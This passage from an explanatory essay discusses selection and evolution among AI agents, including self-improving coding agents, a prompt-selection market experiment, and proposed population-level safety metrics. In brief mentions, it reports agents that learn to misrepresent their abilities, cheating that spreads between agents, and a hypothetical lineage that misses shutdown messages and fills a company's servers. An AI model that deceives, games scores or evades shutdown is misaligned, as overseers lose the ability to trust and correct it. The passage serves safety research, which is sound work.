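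Müller and colleagues thought some current research was "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Their most striking example was the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system in which coding agents improve their own code. The system picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests it. Agents that do well are more likely to produce further versions. As Boudry pointed out, people chose the two tests (fixing real software bugs and solving programming exercises), so the process is breeding by his definition.

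He is right about the 2025 system on this point, but later work has weakened the argument. The Cambridge Machine Learning Systems Lab's *Who Evaluates the Evaluator* (2026) explains that agents of this kind tend to improve for a while and then stop, partly because a fixed test can measure only so much. In July 2026 the lab's researchers announced a way around this limit, the Red Queen Gödel Machine. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes how the evaluation changes along with the agent, becoming harder as it improves.

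The Red Queen Gödel Machine lies between the breeding and feral scenarios. People still start the process and can stop it, so the agents are not feral. But people no longer set every standard for an agent's success, and control over those standards was a large part of why the earlier system counted as breeding.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a theoretical paper from November 2026, compares systems that direct their own changes with Darwinian evolution, in which variation is undirected, and Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit what their parents learned. Self-directed systems can also influence how fast they improve. If the measure of success is mistaken, these abilities may lead them sooner to the behaviour it rewards without correcting the mistake. The paper therefore recommends that people check the measure independently and not rely on the systems' own assessments.

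This complicates Boudry and Friederich's view that intelligent direction makes evolution less Darwinian and so less worrying. Direction helps when whoever directs the process wants the right thing. A fast search for the wrong thing may be worse than a slow one, because people have less time to notice the mistake.

### Selection among language models

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (October 2026), Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues applied selection directly to language models. They created groups of 20 agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

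Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a small piece of text) they wrote. The model replaced each bankrupt agent by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. Agents had no information about the payment rules, no feedback and no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not plan to survive.

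Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version without money, in which they removed two random agents each round and copied random survivors. They repeated each version ten times.

| Version | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per task, first round | Tokens per task, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
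| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

When errors were heavily penalised, an agent had to answer 80 per cent of the questions correctly to break even. The first agents fell far short, and their successors had prompts with instructions to work step by step and check their calculations. When producing text was heavily penalised, prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" came to dominate. The agents wrote half as much and nearly always gave the wrong answer. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder.

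Selection was still under way in that market. An agent that earns 100 units a round and writes 160 tokens still loses 60 units, so the average agent would go bankrupt after about 17 rounds. With more time, prompts might have become even terser.

In the neutral version, agents seemed to become more accurate even though accuracy had no effect on which ones survived. With only ten runs, this might be chance, or the model may tend to add helpful instructions whenever it rewrites a prompt. In the Price equation, such a tendency belongs to the last term and is not selection. The differences from the neutral version show that selection caused the fall in both accuracy and text when tokens were expensive, and part of the rise in accuracy when errors were fined. The increase in text under fines could have had another cause.

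The results partly support both sides of the dispute. As Hendrycks argued, selection can change the behaviour of AI systems that are unaware of it. It can also destroy a trait that nobody meant to remove. The charge applied only to text, but accuracy fell as the agents wrote less, because the model calculates better when it writes out its working. Yet the market that penalised errors produced accurate agents, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. The experimenters controlled every payment and every copy, so both markets were breeder scenarios, one of them with a badly chosen criterion. None of the agents could resist removal, so the experiment offers no evidence about whether selection would have favoured agents that could.

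Pilgrim and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, in which agents could give resources to one another over ten generations. After each generation, the better-scoring half survived and advised the newcomers on strategy. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased with GPT-4o and showed no reliable increase with Gemini 1.5. These differences count against any general claim that selection makes AI systems selfish or cooperative. However, the experiment had no version without selection, so it cannot show how much of the change was due to selection.

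In another experiment, by Zonghao Ying and colleagues (2026), agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results. They learned to win more contracts by misrepresenting their abilities. Each agent changed itself and none replaced another, so this is a case of learning under competition.

### Imitation between agents

Bad behaviour can also spread without any agent disappearing. An agent that has always done its tasks honestly might start to cheat after it sees a teammate get a good score that way.

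The Price equation shows why this is not yet selection among agents. If one of ten agents always cheats, and six of the nine honest ones start cheating when they see it succeed, the share of cheats rises from 10 to 70 per cent. But the same ten agents are still running, and each has one successor, itself, so the covariance between cheating and number of successors is zero. The whole change comes from the equation's last term, because the agents themselves have changed.

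The spread of cheating would become selection among agents if cheating affected which agents people kept. Suppose a company ran many teams, deleted those with low scores and copied the memories of the best into the next batch. If cheats scored higher, they would leave more successors, and cheating would spread even among agents that never saw one another. Imitation could speed this up by giving the company more cheats to select.

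A habit can also be a replicator, with agents as its carriers. Cheating may compete with honest methods for adoption by agents. To show selection among habits, an experimenter would need to compare how readily agents copy each one and track them over several rounds of copying. If agents imitate whatever they see accepted, honest methods might spread as well as cheating.

### Measuring whether a population is evolving

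The distinction between breeders and ecosystems is of little use to regulators who cannot tell which one they are dealing with. Rana and Singh (2026) therefore call for measurable thresholds in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. They want risk assessments to cover the whole system of agents around a model and examine how far that system can evolve. Most assessments cover only whether the model itself is capable, biased or deceptive.

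*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) suggests measuring how the safety of a lineage changes from one version to the next. For a population, it suggests tracking how many systems exceed a danger threshold, how varied their strategies are and how fast unsafe behaviour spreads. Testers also need to separate the rate of harm from the total. If the number of agents triples while the number of incidents doubles, incidents per agent fall by a third even though there are more incidents overall.

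Records of descent could reveal changes that ordinary tests miss. In the example of the missed shutdown messages, all 1,000 agents would pass tests of skill and politeness, but the records would show that the offspring of ten of them had filled half the company's servers within three weeks.
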